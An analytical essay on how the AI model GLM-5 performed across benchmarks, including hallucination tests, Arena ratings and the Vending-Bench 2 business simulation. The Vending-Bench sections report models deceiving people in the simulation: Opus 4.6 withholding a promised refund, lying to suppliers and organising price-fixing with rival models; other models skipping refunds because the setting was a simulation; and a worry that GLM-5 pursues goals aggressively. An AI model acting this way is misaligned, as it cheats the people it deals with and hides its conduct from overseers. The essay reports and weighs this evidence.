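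The full results are close to these estimates. Artificial Analysis' results page for the test, *AA-Omniscience*, listed the accuracy and hallucination rates below in early March 2026. The other columns are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Partial or no answer (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 6.9 | 90.3 | −35 |
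| GLM-5 | 26.9 | 24.9 | 48.3 | 34.0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.4 | 32.9 | 20.7 | 61.3 | 14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.8 | 41.9 | 6.3 | 86.9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 11.4 | 79.7 | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 90.9 | 16 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17.4 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 26.2 | −4 |

GLM-5's index is 2 in this table, not −1, but the model probably did not change. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported January scores of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and 10 for Opus 4.5, and by March both had also risen by about three points. Such a uniform shift suggests that Artificial Analysis corrected some questions or changed how it marked them. Chance is a less likely explanation, because Jackson and colleagues found very little variation when they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models.

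The fall in accuracy does not show that GLM-5 knows less than GLM-4.7, because a model that almost always guesses will sometimes guess correctly, and it loses those points when it starts to abstain. Out of 6,000 questions, GLM-5 gave 144 fewer correct answers than GLM-4.7 and 2,340 fewer incorrect ones, or about 16 fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost. That is a very good trade for most users. However, the figures do rule out a large gain in knowledge from the extra parameters.

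Artificial Analysis gave reduced hallucination as one of the main reasons for GLM-5's eight-point rise on the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 5 per cent of the current index to the absence of hallucination and 10 per cent to accuracy on the same test. If version 4.0 used similar weights, the 56-point fall in hallucination would have added almost three points to GLM-5's score, about a third of its gain over GLM-4.7. Those points would have come from declining to answer rather than from solving problems that GLM-4.7 could not.

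### Did GLM-5 lead the industry in reliability?

VentureBeat wrote that GLM-5 had achieved a record-low hallucination rate and that, with a score of −1, it led the AI industry in "knowledge reliability", ahead of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The second claim was already wrong when VentureBeat published it. The index is the test's measure of reliability, and GLM-5's score of −1 means it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 all had positive scores in January, and Opus 4.6 had taken second place a few days before GLM-5 came out. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge an oddity of the index: a model that refused every question would have scored 0, higher than GLM-5.

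VentureBeat had a better source for the record, since Artificial Analysis wrote that GLM-5 had the lowest level of hallucination among the models tested. But the firm's own paper had reported a lower rate, 26 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in November 2025. Artificial Analysis may have been referring only to the models in its launch charts. The most one can say for the claim is that GLM-5's rate was far below those of the leading models of the time. By April, two versions of Grok 4.20 had rates of 17 and 22 per cent, according to a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

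A low hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to reliability. Google's Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model meant for simple jobs, had a rate of 32 per cent in March, slightly lower than GLM-5's, but it answered fewer than 1 per cent of the questions correctly.

Excluding partial answers, 52 per cent of the answers GLM-5 gave were correct, compared with 59 per cent for Opus 4.6, 55 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 31 per cent for GLM-4.7. GLM-5 came close to the 5 February models on this measure, but it answered far fewer questions.

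GLM-5 is arguably preferable where mistakes are serious, because it gave fewer wrong answers overall than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The index gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. GLM-5 would score higher than Opus 4.6 if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about two and a half times the credit for a right one, and higher than GPT-5.3-Codex if it were more than about one and a half times. At such penalties, however, all three models do worse than one that never answers, and a sensible user would look the facts up.

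Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with less factual knowledge but a good ability to detect gaps in it may suit work with tools, since they can look up what is missing with a search engine. That would fit what Z.ai built GLM-5 to do. AA-Omniscience does not test this suggestion, because it gives the models no tools. It also does not show how often GLM-5 abstains without being told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

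### Results from Vals AI

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work such as law and finance, ran GLM-5 on its own suite as soon as the model came out. Its page on GLM-5 lists Z.ai as the default provider, so compression by an outside host probably did not affect the results.

GLM-5 came seventh of all models on Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, beating Kimi K2.5, until then the best open-weight model, by nine percentage points. On Finance Agent, a test of financial research, it scored just over 50 per cent and came eleventh. It also beat Kimi K2.5 by almost five points on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, although it took nearly twice as long.

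A day later, Vals AI added results from two private tests. GLM-5 came 50th on CaseLaw, which covers court decisions, and 48th on TaxEval, which covers tax questions. Kimi K2.5 also ranked above GLM-5 on Vals AI's overall index because it did better on a test of corporate finance documents. GLM-5 cost two and a half times as much to run as Kimi K2.5.

These ranks are less precise than scores, and they depend on which models Vals AI had tested by then. The notes compare GLM-5 mainly with Kimi K2.5 and give no figures for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Still, GLM-5 came seventh on one test and 50th on another, so its performance is hard to summarize with a single number. Vals AI ranked it near the top in command-line work and much lower in law and tax.

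Newer models have since overtaken GLM-5 in the rankings. Its best ranking is now 42nd of 151 on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, with a score of 84.1 per cent.

### Public tasks and unseen tasks

The critics who called GLM-5 benchmaxxed implied that it would do worse on tasks its developers could not have seen. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and τ²-Bench are public, so anyone can train a model on similar ones. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the AA-Omniscience questions private, and the coding leaderboard SWE-rebench keeps adding new problems. If tuning explains GLM-5's public scores, the gap between it and the American models should be wider on the private and new tests.

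At first sight it is much wider:

| Test | Tasks | GLM-5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | public | 98 | 92 | 86 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (developers' own figures) | public | 56 | 65 | 77 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2026 | new | 42 | 53 | not given |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | mostly private | 27 | 46 | 52 |

GLM-5 is ahead of Opus 4.6 on one public test and nine points behind on the other. It is 11 points behind on new coding problems and almost 20 behind on private factual questions. Vals AI's results have the same pattern, with GLM-5 ranking high on the public Terminal-Bench and low on the private CaseLaw and TaxEval.

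But the tests differ in what they measure as well as in secrecy. AA-Omniscience measures memory for facts, which depends heavily on what a developer put into the training data, and a model can be excellent at programming and still answer few questions about contract law correctly. The AA-Omniscience accuracy score also penalises GLM-5 for abstaining. CaseLaw and TaxEval are private, but they test law and tax, which Z.ai did not present as GLM-5's strengths.

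SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench allow the fairest comparison because they test the same skill, using real GitHub issues. GLM-5 scored 77.8 against Opus 4.5's 80.9 on the public issues in SWE-bench Verified and 42.1 against 43.8 on the new issues in SWE-rebench, or 96 per cent of Opus 4.5's score on each. These results show no sign that GLM-5 depends on familiar tasks more than Opus 4.5 does, although the errors on SWE-rebench are large enough to hide a small difference.

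The comparison with GLM-4.7 is less favourable, since most of GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified disappeared on SWE-rebench. This is compatible with the result for Opus 4.5 if tuning to public benchmarks inflated all three models' scores to some extent.

GLM-5 trails Opus 4.6 by nine points in one coding comparison and 11 in the other. The developers' different settings on Terminal-Bench could easily account for the two-point difference between these gaps, so both suggest that Opus 4.6 is better at programming, on old and new problems.

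The comparison between public and private tests is somewhat worse for GLM-5 in law. The model ranks 42nd on LegalBench, whose tasks are public, after nine months in which many stronger models have joined the table. It ranked 50th on the private CaseLaw test in its first week, when it had fewer competitors. Tuning to public tests could explain this difference, but so could an ability to reason well about a text it is given combined with little knowledge of court decisions. The AA-Omniscience results make the second explanation plausible.

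The gap widens on private tests mainly because those tests cover knowledge and professional fields in which GLM-5 is weak. This matters to buyers, since a model that is nearly as good as Opus 4.6 on average may be far behind it in their own field. But the wider gap is not good evidence that Z.ai tuned GLM-5 to the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has published a sample of the AA-Omniscience questions and kept the rest private, so comparing each model's accuracy on the two sets would be a better test of tuning for the knowledge questions.

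### Why the score later fell

GLM-5's current Intelligence Index score is much lower than 50. Artificial Analysis' current release page for *GLM-5* lists a score of 28 on version 4.3.2 of the index. The model scored 40 on the earlier version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.7 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. GLM-5 (Reasoning)*.

Artificial Analysis has replaced much of the test suite; the model itself has not become worse. Version 4.1, released in June 2026, dropped IFBench and the telecom test on which GLM-5 had scored 98 per cent, and added harder versions of GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench. By version 4.3.2 the firm had removed GPQA Diamond, moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and added three tests of office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September that one of these, GDP.pdf, consists of questions about 100 long documents, and that a task earns credit only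 if the answer meets every criterion.

Newer and much stronger models also lost points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with 60 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored 50 on version 4.3, where the best models of September 2026 reached only 53, as Artificial Analysis reported. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 21 points, compared with GLM-5's 22. It fell from 54 on version 4.0 to 33 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh)*, on almost the same tests as GLM-5's 28.

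Private test sets now make up 40 per cent of the index, twice their share in version 4.1, yet GLM-5's deficit to GPT-5.3-Codex grew only from four points to five. However, Artificial Analysis marks GLM-5's 40 and 28 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 33 as estimates, pending independent evaluation. These later scores therefore don't settle the argument about unseen tasks, because an estimate cannot show how a model would perform on private tasks it has not attempted.

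## Pairwise comparisons by a model judge and by users

Slide decks, web pages and advice have no answer key, so testers can show a judge two models' attempts at the same task, ask which is better, and rank the models from many such comparisons. Two of these rankings included GLM-5 on the day it was released. It came third in GDPval-AA, which covers office work and uses another AI model as the judge, and eleventh in Text Arena, where members of the public vote.

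### From ratings to win rates

Both rankings give each model an Elo rating, a kind of score first used for chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each model should win. Against an opponent whose rating is *D* points higher, a model's expected win rate is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

If the ratings are equal, *D* is 0 and *P* is one half. A model 100 points behind should win 36 per cent of the time, and one 400 points behind should win 9 per cent.

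On 6 March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* rated Opus 4.6 at 1606 and GLM-5 at 1413. With a gap of 193 points, the judge should prefer GLM-5's work to Opus 4.6's about 25 per cent of the time (1/(1 + 10^(193/400)) ≈ 0.25).

This figure is a prediction based on every model's results, not a count of matches between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6. The formula uses a single strength for each model against all opponents, so the figure would not show whether GLM-5 did unusually well or badly against Opus.

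### Office tasks with an AI judge

GDPval is a set of 220 public tasks, covering nine industries, that OpenAI wrote with working professionals. In one, the model plays a department supervisor in an electronics shop and must write a daily task list that staff can divide up each morning and initial as they finish. Other tasks call for slides, spreadsheets or diagrams.

In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis runs these tasks through Stirrup, its open-source agent software, which lets each model run commands and browse the web. When GLM-5 came out, a model could take up to 100 turns on a task, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then compared two models' work without being told which model had produced which.

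Artificial Analysis' launch note, *GLM-5*, gave the model a rating of 1412, below only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.3-Codex was probably not in the ranking yet, because it later received a higher rating than GLM-5. By 6 March the table included all of these models (the ratings are for versions with reasoning switched on):

| Model | Rating | Margin of error | GLM-5's expected win rate (%) |
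|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1606 | −36 / +42 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1462 | −32 / +36 | 43 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1459 | −35 / +38 | 43 |
| GLM-5 | 1413 | −28 / +32 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1400 | −25 / +34 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1289 | −32 / +34 | 67 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1207 | −28 / +30 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1201 | −34 / +30 | 77 |

Opus 4.6 has a secure lead. Even if its true rating were at the bottom of its range and GLM-5's at the top, GLM-5 would win only a third of the time. The ranges for GLM-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex overlap, so the table does not establish which is better at this work. It is also weak evidence about programming, the work OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex for. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than the older GPT-5.2 on office tasks, but it was far ahead of GLM-5 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

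GLM-5 matched Opus 4.5 here, as it did on the Intelligence Index, and improved greatly on GLM-4.7. Some of that improvement may be in presentation. Latent Space noted that Z.ai had concentrated on producing PDF, Word and Excel files. Training of that kind could make a document look more professional without making it more accurate.

### Objections to the judge

A model judge may favour its own work or that of related models. Artificial Analysis tested its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, extensively for this bias and found none, according to *Artificial Analysis*, a set of notes on an interview with the firm's founders. The ratings support this finding, since Gemini 3 Pro itself is 212 points below GLM-5. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, led six of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index in February but did not lead GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A strong bias towards the Gemini models is therefore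 unlikely, though a neutral judge might have rated them even lower.

The judge could have other biases that these ratings would not reveal. In a blog post for the company Sealmetrics, Jiménez writes that model judges tend to favor longer answers and that the order in which two answers appear can affect their choice. The post does not measure either effect in GDPval-AA. If the judge favors longer answers, a long, well-formatted report could beat a shorter one with correct figures.

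In April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, wrote that having Gemini 3.1 judge answers to public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026). He wanted people to stop reporting the results. His dismissal goes too far, because the ranking matches other tests in placing Opus 4.6 ahead of GLM-5 and GLM-5 ahead of GLM-4.7. But his objection is a reason to trust the exact ratings less, because developers can train on tasks like the public ones and the ratings don't show whether a human expert would have chosen the same winners.

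In June, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of models and raised the limit to 250 turns. For a related test, its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a panel reduces bias towards the judge's own model family. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), Mollick still objected to the use of AI judges and found the new human baseline unclear.

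Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000 on the June scale. GLM-5's rating of 1412 comes from the earlier scale, where 1000 was the rating of GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, so that rating does not mean that GLM-5 does office work better than people.

### Users' votes in the Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user enters a request, sees two unnamed models' answers side by side and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026) places in the same family as chess Elo. The Elo formula for converting rating differences into expected win rates therefore also applies to Arena ratings.

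Arena announced GLM-5's first text rating, 1452, on 11 February, in a post that TestingCatalog's *Z.AI launched GLM-5, new open-source model on chat and APIs* (2026) reproduced. GLM-5 ranked first among open models and eleventh overall, on a par with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting. It was only 11 points above GLM-4.7, a model half its size, which implies that users would prefer GLM-5 in ordinary conversation just under 52 per cent of the time.

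Codesota listed Opus 4.6 at 1502 in March, 50 points above GLM-5's launch rating. That gap implies that GLM-5 would win 43 per cent of comparisons between the two, though this is approximate because the ratings date from different months. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has no entry adding GPT-5.3-Codex to the text ranking. Arena added the model to Code Arena on 12 March, where it runs inside OpenAI's Codex software, but the changelog does not list its rating.

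In Code Arena, users compare web pages and applications that the models have built. GLM-5 was rated 1449 and ranked sixth overall, tied with Gemini 3 Pro, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Opus 4.6 was rated 1567, so GLM-5 should win about 34 per cent of comparisons with it. GLM-5 was again the highest-ranked open model, but it was practically tied with Kimi K2.5, which was two points behind.

Later in March, Codesota's *Best Open-Weight Models* ranked GLM-5 eighth in Code Arena and described it as "just 7% behind" Opus 4.6. A percentage of an Elo rating has no meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing any predicted result. Codesota gave Opus 4.6 a rating of 1548, so a 7% gap is about 108 points, and GLM-5 would lose roughly two out of three comparisons with Opus 4.6.

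*GLM-5*, Z.ai's technical report, describes the model as on a par overall with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the Arena. It does not mention Opus 4.6 in that comparison, although Arena had added it to both rankings on 6 February. Z.ai could have included Opus 4.6 without running any tests of its own.

### What voters can miss

Many prompts in the Arena are too easy to show which of two strong models is better. In November 2025, Arena classed about a third of all prompts as hard and only 5.5 per cent as expert level. If both models answer an easy question correctly, the vote depends on tone, layout or chance. Two models can therefore score close together in Text Arena and still differ widely on difficult work.

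Voters also may not check what they are shown. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5 often missed a requirement when it built web applications, and a Code Arena user who tries only the main buttons could easily overlook the omission. However, users know better than an outside judge what they wanted, because they wrote the request.

Style and length can sway people as well as model judges, and Arena has acknowledged that style affects votes. In August 2025 it switched its search ranking to an ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation while it studied the effect of style there, which implies that it was already adjusting the chat ranking for style. Such an adjustment can correct for features a program can count, such as length, but correcting for a confident or flattering tone is much harder.

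In May 2026, Arena reported two more biases, in a new kind of vote that it had begun collecting in March. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had given the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena corrected for both. Neither could have affected GLM-5's launch rating, because Arena had not yet started collecting those votes.

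That first rating has a different weakness. Arena published it on the day Z.ai released GLM-5, so it probably relied on votes from anonymous testing before the release. Arena's policy is to mark such scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

### Third place and eleventh place

The expected win rates look quite different from the ranks:

| GLM-5's opponent | GDPval-AA (%) | Text Arena (%) | Code Arena (%) |
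|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 43 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 43 | not listed | not given |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67 | not given | 50 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 52 | not given |

GLM-5 scored much closer to Opus 4.6 in Text Arena, where it ranked eleventh, than on GDPval-AA, where it ranked third. In Text Arena it trailed Opus 4.6 by about 50 points, and several other models scored between them. On GDPval-AA it trailed by nearly 200 points, but at launch only GPT-5.2 scored between them.

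A model's rank also depends on how the list counts its entries. Arena lists Opus 4.6 with and without extended reasoning as separate entries, and had added both before GLM-5 arrived. Artificial Analysis' launch note appears to have counted each model once.

The GDPval-AA table of 6 March lists variants of the same model separately, and GLM-5 is eleventh there too, with a rating one point higher than at launch. The ten entries above it belong to only six models. Three of those, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and probably GPT-5.3-Codex, had been added since GLM-5's launch. The other three are Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 is only three points ahead, in its non-reasoning version. On 18 March, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had GLM-5 in thirteenth place, although its rating had fallen by only five points. Two new Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.7 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro,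 had entered above it.

The lists also differ in which rivals they include. Grok 4.1 was in Text Arena's top ten until March, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), but the only version of it on GDPval-AA was Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored more than 350 points below GLM-5.

Finally, the tasks require different abilities. Gemini 3 Pro tied with GLM-5 at building web pages but would lose to it about three times out of four on office work, where a model has to use tools over many turns and deliver finished files. Z.ai trained GLM-5 for long tasks with tools, so one would expect it to do better there than in conversation. The judge may also account for some of the difference, but GDPval-AA and the Arena differ in both tasks and judges, so comparing them cannot show how much.

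## A simulated business and what its traces showed

Vending-Bench 2 tests whether a model can run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs, an AI safety company founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, built the benchmark. A model's score is its bank balance on the last day.

### How the simulation works

The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine in place. It goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It must find suppliers online, negotiate with them by email, order stock, fill the machine and set prices. Sales depend on the price, the day, the season and the weather, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of Andon's rules and leaderboard. Some suppliers ask unreasonable prices or try to substitute something else for what they offered. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers fail, and customers ask for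 refunds.

A run takes thousands of messages, far more than the model can process at once. Andon's software keeps about 69,000 tokens in context and trims the rest, so the model has to write notes to keep track of details such as which supplier cheated it. Andon also charges the model $100 for every million tokens it writes.

In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with both founders, Backlund said Andon uses the same simple software for every model to avoid favouring any. The founders conceded that their prompt might still suit some models better than others, for reasons people cannot see. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Developers at elizaOS, an open-source project for AI agents, found in May 2026 that Andon had not published the test's code, and they wrote their own version from the paper on the original Vending-Bench.

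### GLM-5's balance

Andon ran GLM-5's test itself, according to Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5*, so the result is more independent than most of the scores Z.ai published for its model. Z.ai did not give the number of runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the leaderboard, says on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that each score is an average of five runs, so GLM-5's presumably is too.

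| Model | Final balance | Gain on the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $7,518 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $5,940 | $5,440 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | $4,978 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 | $4,467 |
| GLM-5 | $4,432 | $3,932 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | $3,091 |
| GLM-4.7 | $2,377 | $1,877 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $1,198 | $698 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $1,034 | $534 |

GLM-5 earned about half as much as Opus 4.6 and 72 per cent as much as GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT-5.3-Codex figure is less certain than the others because it comes only from the leaderboard summary, which dates from after GLM-5.1's release. Futurism confirms that Opus 4.6's balance of just over $8,000 is an average of five runs.

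Among open-weight models, GLM-5 had a much larger lead here than on most other tests. It earned twice as much as GLM-4.7 and more than five times as much as Kimi K2.5, which had come close to it on the Intelligence Index and in Code Arena.

Five runs is a small sample, and Z.ai's table does not show how much they varied, so the $535 gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 could easily be luck. The gap of nearly $3,600 between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 is much less likely to be luck. All of these models did badly by human standards, since Andon estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. GLM-5's balance was 7 per cent of that and Opus 4.6's was 13 per cent.

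A high balance may also reflect training specifically for business. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) said that Opus 4.8 had done much worse than Opus 4.7. This surprised him until he read in Anthropic's system card that the company had removed training meant to develop business skills. He did not say whether Opus 4.6 had received that training. If it had, some of its lead over GLM-5 would be weak evidence of better performance outside business.

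Petersson also showed an estimate that the best Chinese models trail the best Western ones on this test by about 131 days. The GLM models fit it well. GLM-5, released 79 days after Opus 4.5, had not caught up with it, but GLM-5.1, released 134 days after Opus 4.5, had passed it with $5,634. The estimated lag is shorter than Lambert's six months, but it covers only one test and leaves out every model that failed to make a profit.

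### Petersson's reading of the traces

To learn how a model earned its money, someone has to read the trace, the full record of what the model wrote and did, because the balance doesn't show it. Petersson told Latent Space about an example from the first version of the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business, but the simulation had no way to do this. When $2 kept leaving its account every day, it reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime.

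Petersson spent hours reading GLM-5's traces and posted his impression on X. He called GLM-5 "an incredibly effective model, but far less situationally aware". He wrote that it achieved its goals through aggressive tactics but did not reason about its situation or draw on experience. He found this scary and wrote that "this is how you get a paperclip maximizer." VentureBeat quoted the post in its article on the launch.

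Situational awareness is a model's grasp of itself and its circumstances. It includes knowing that it is an AI, noticing whether it is in a test or dealing with real people, and understanding how its actions will affect them. Petersson did not say which of these he found lacking. He may have meant that GLM-5 did not notice the simulation, or that it rarely considered its circumstances. His complaint about experience suggests the second. But using experience in this test depends partly on keeping good notes, so the problem may have been poor note-taking instead.

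The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer in a 2003 thought experiment. Someone gives a powerful AI the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including the resources people need to live. It does this because its goal gives it no reason to spare people, not because it is hostile to them.

The comparison captures the narrowness that worried Petersson, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous GLM-5 is. Bostrom's machine would have to understand its situation extremely well to outwit everyone who tried to stop it, and a model that does not reason about its situation would be bad at that. Petersson was presumably describing a tendency he would not want in a more capable system. The remark also fits his comment in an online discussion that he worries more about losing control of AI than about people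 misusing it.

Andon does not appear to have published the traces behind Petersson's remark about GLM-5, any examples of the aggressive tactics, or a report on the model like the ones it wrote about Claude models. Petersson's later talk covers GLM-5.2's score but not GLM-5's behaviour. Maxime Labonne's review mentioned early users who thought GLM-5's situational awareness lagged behind Claude's. Labonne may have been repeating Petersson's remark rather than reporting independent support for it, because VentureBeat had presented Petersson as one of those early users.

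### Opus 4.6 in the same simulation

Andon wrote much more about Opus 4.6, in a report published the day Anthropic released the model. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary on a site for Claude users, recounts the main incidents. In one, a customer complained about an expired Snickers bar, and Opus 4.6 promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it.

In his talk, Petersson showed a longer passage of the model's reasoning. Opus 4.6 considered telling Bonnie that the payment was on its way, but rejected this as dishonest. It decided to send the money "and be done with it", then changed its mind because "every dollar matters". It also reasoned that answering more of her emails would cost more than $3.50 in time. This was a weak excuse, since $3.50 buys 35,000 tokens at Andon's rate, far more than a few emails need. At the end of the year, the model listed refund avoidance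 among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers too. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been ordering from their competitors. The supplier gave it a 40 per cent discount. It also cited competing offers that do not appear in the simulation's records.

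The price-fixing happened in a separate mode called Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing vending machines at the same location. Opus 4.6 persuaded Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it supplies at a mark-up of 22 to 75 per cent. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones secret.

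GLM-5's $4,432 comes from the ordinary mode, in which a model has no competitors to collude with. Andon has not reported how GLM-5 behaves in the Arena, so nobody knows whether it would have joined a cartel there, though it might well have, since all three of Opus 4.6's competitors did. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that models from three developers had begun coordinating prices in a later test. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, but soon sold below it.

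Opus 4.6 also seemed to know that its business was not real. It wrote of "in-game time" and called the notice at the end of the year "the simulation". Inc. quoted Andon's judgement that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models". According to Claude World, Andon was not particularly alarmed, because nobody real was affected. But Andon thought the results raised safety questions as developers move from training helpful assistants to training models to achieve goals through reinforcement learning. That concern also applies to GLM-5, since Z.ai relied heavily on reinforcement learning to prepare it for agentic tasks.

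### Two different worries

Petersson worried that GLM-5 pursues a goal without considering its setting. If such a model ran a real shop, it might cheat a supplier because nothing prompted it to stop and think, and it might not notice when the stakes had risen. Opus 4.6 is worrying for a different reason, because it did consider its setting, recognised that one of its plans was dishonest, and still kept Bonnie's money.

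It is not obvious which is worse. A model that does not notice a test will probably behave much the same way outside it, so people can learn its faults in advance. Opus 4.6's behaviour is harder to interpret. It may have cheated Bonnie only because it knew she did not exist, or it might have cheated a real customer too. The simulation cannot show which is true, and Petersson himself doubts how far anyone can trust such tests. Partly for this reason, Andon has since put models in charge of a real shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

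Later Claude models show that awareness of being in a simulation can make a model behave better or worse. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 refused to fix prices because it thought this was risky and "probably against the rules". In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon wrote that the model seemed to avoid unethical actions because it feared the consequences, whereas models before Opus 4.6 had often given ethical reasons. If GLM-5 did lack this awareness, that alone would not make it safer or more dangerous than Opus 4.6.

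Traces are also an imperfect record of what a model has noticed, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. A model that writes out less of its reasoning will look less aware than one that writes out more. Petersson does not say in his post how he allowed for this.

### Why the two accounts do not rank the models

A fair comparison would require going through both models' traces with the same rules and counting how often each model lied, to whom and with what harm. Andon has published neither such counts nor a set of rules for what Petersson treated as an aggressive tactic or a sign of awareness. Petersson helped to build the test and has studied many models' behaviour in it, so his impression deserves some weight, but another expert might have read the same traces differently.

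His post also describes no specific incidents, so GLM-5's aggressive tactics could have been hard bargaining or something worse than keeping a customer's $3.50. Opus 4.6 looks worse by the number of known incidents, but only because Andon described its conduct in detail. Neither account covers whether the models refuse harmful requests, which is a separate part of safety.

The instructions make both models' behaviour harder to judge. Andon tells each model to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over the year, and scores it only on that balance. A model that bluffs its suppliers is arguably following orders. Petersson answers that Andon never asks for fraud or collusion, but creates incentives like those in real life, where tax fraud also pays if nobody finds out. This is reasonable, because a human manager with the same instruction would still have no right to cheat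 customers.

One can also defend Opus 4.6 by comparing the simulation to poker, where bluffing is part of the game and isn't considered lying. That defence only works if the player knows it is a game. If Petersson was right about GLM-5, the model would have less excuse for the same behaviour, but his post does not show that it behaved the same way.

Finally, Andon does business with Anthropic. Backlund told Latent Space that Anthropic was an early customer for Andon's tests of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic later gave Andon space for a real vending machine. By August 2025, Andon had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Claude World reported that Anthropic's alignment team also gave feedback on the Opus 4.6 findings.

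Andon published an unflattering account of Anthropic's newest model despite these ties, so simple favouritism is unlikely to explain Petersson's view of GLM-5. Familiarity with Claude may have played a part. Someone who has read many Claude traces could come to expect a model to comment on its own situation, and be more disturbed by one that doesn't than its actions justify.

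## Safety tests of GLM-5 and what Z.ai disclosed

Petersson's remark was about how GLM-5 behaves while pursuing a permitted goal. Safety testers also check whether a model refuses harmful requests, whether users can trick it into answering them, and whether it would help someone do serious damage. Z.ai published no such results for GLM-5. The main outside evidence is a certificate that the research group EuroSafeAI issued in early 2026, but its most striking figure may not be a real measurement.

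### Z.ai's two documents

Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5*, covers the model's design, training, hardware and benchmark scores at length. It describes no red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluation of misuse or assessment of risks, and gives no refusal rates. The model card, also titled *GLM-5*, has benchmark scores, installation instructions and the licence, but nothing on safety.

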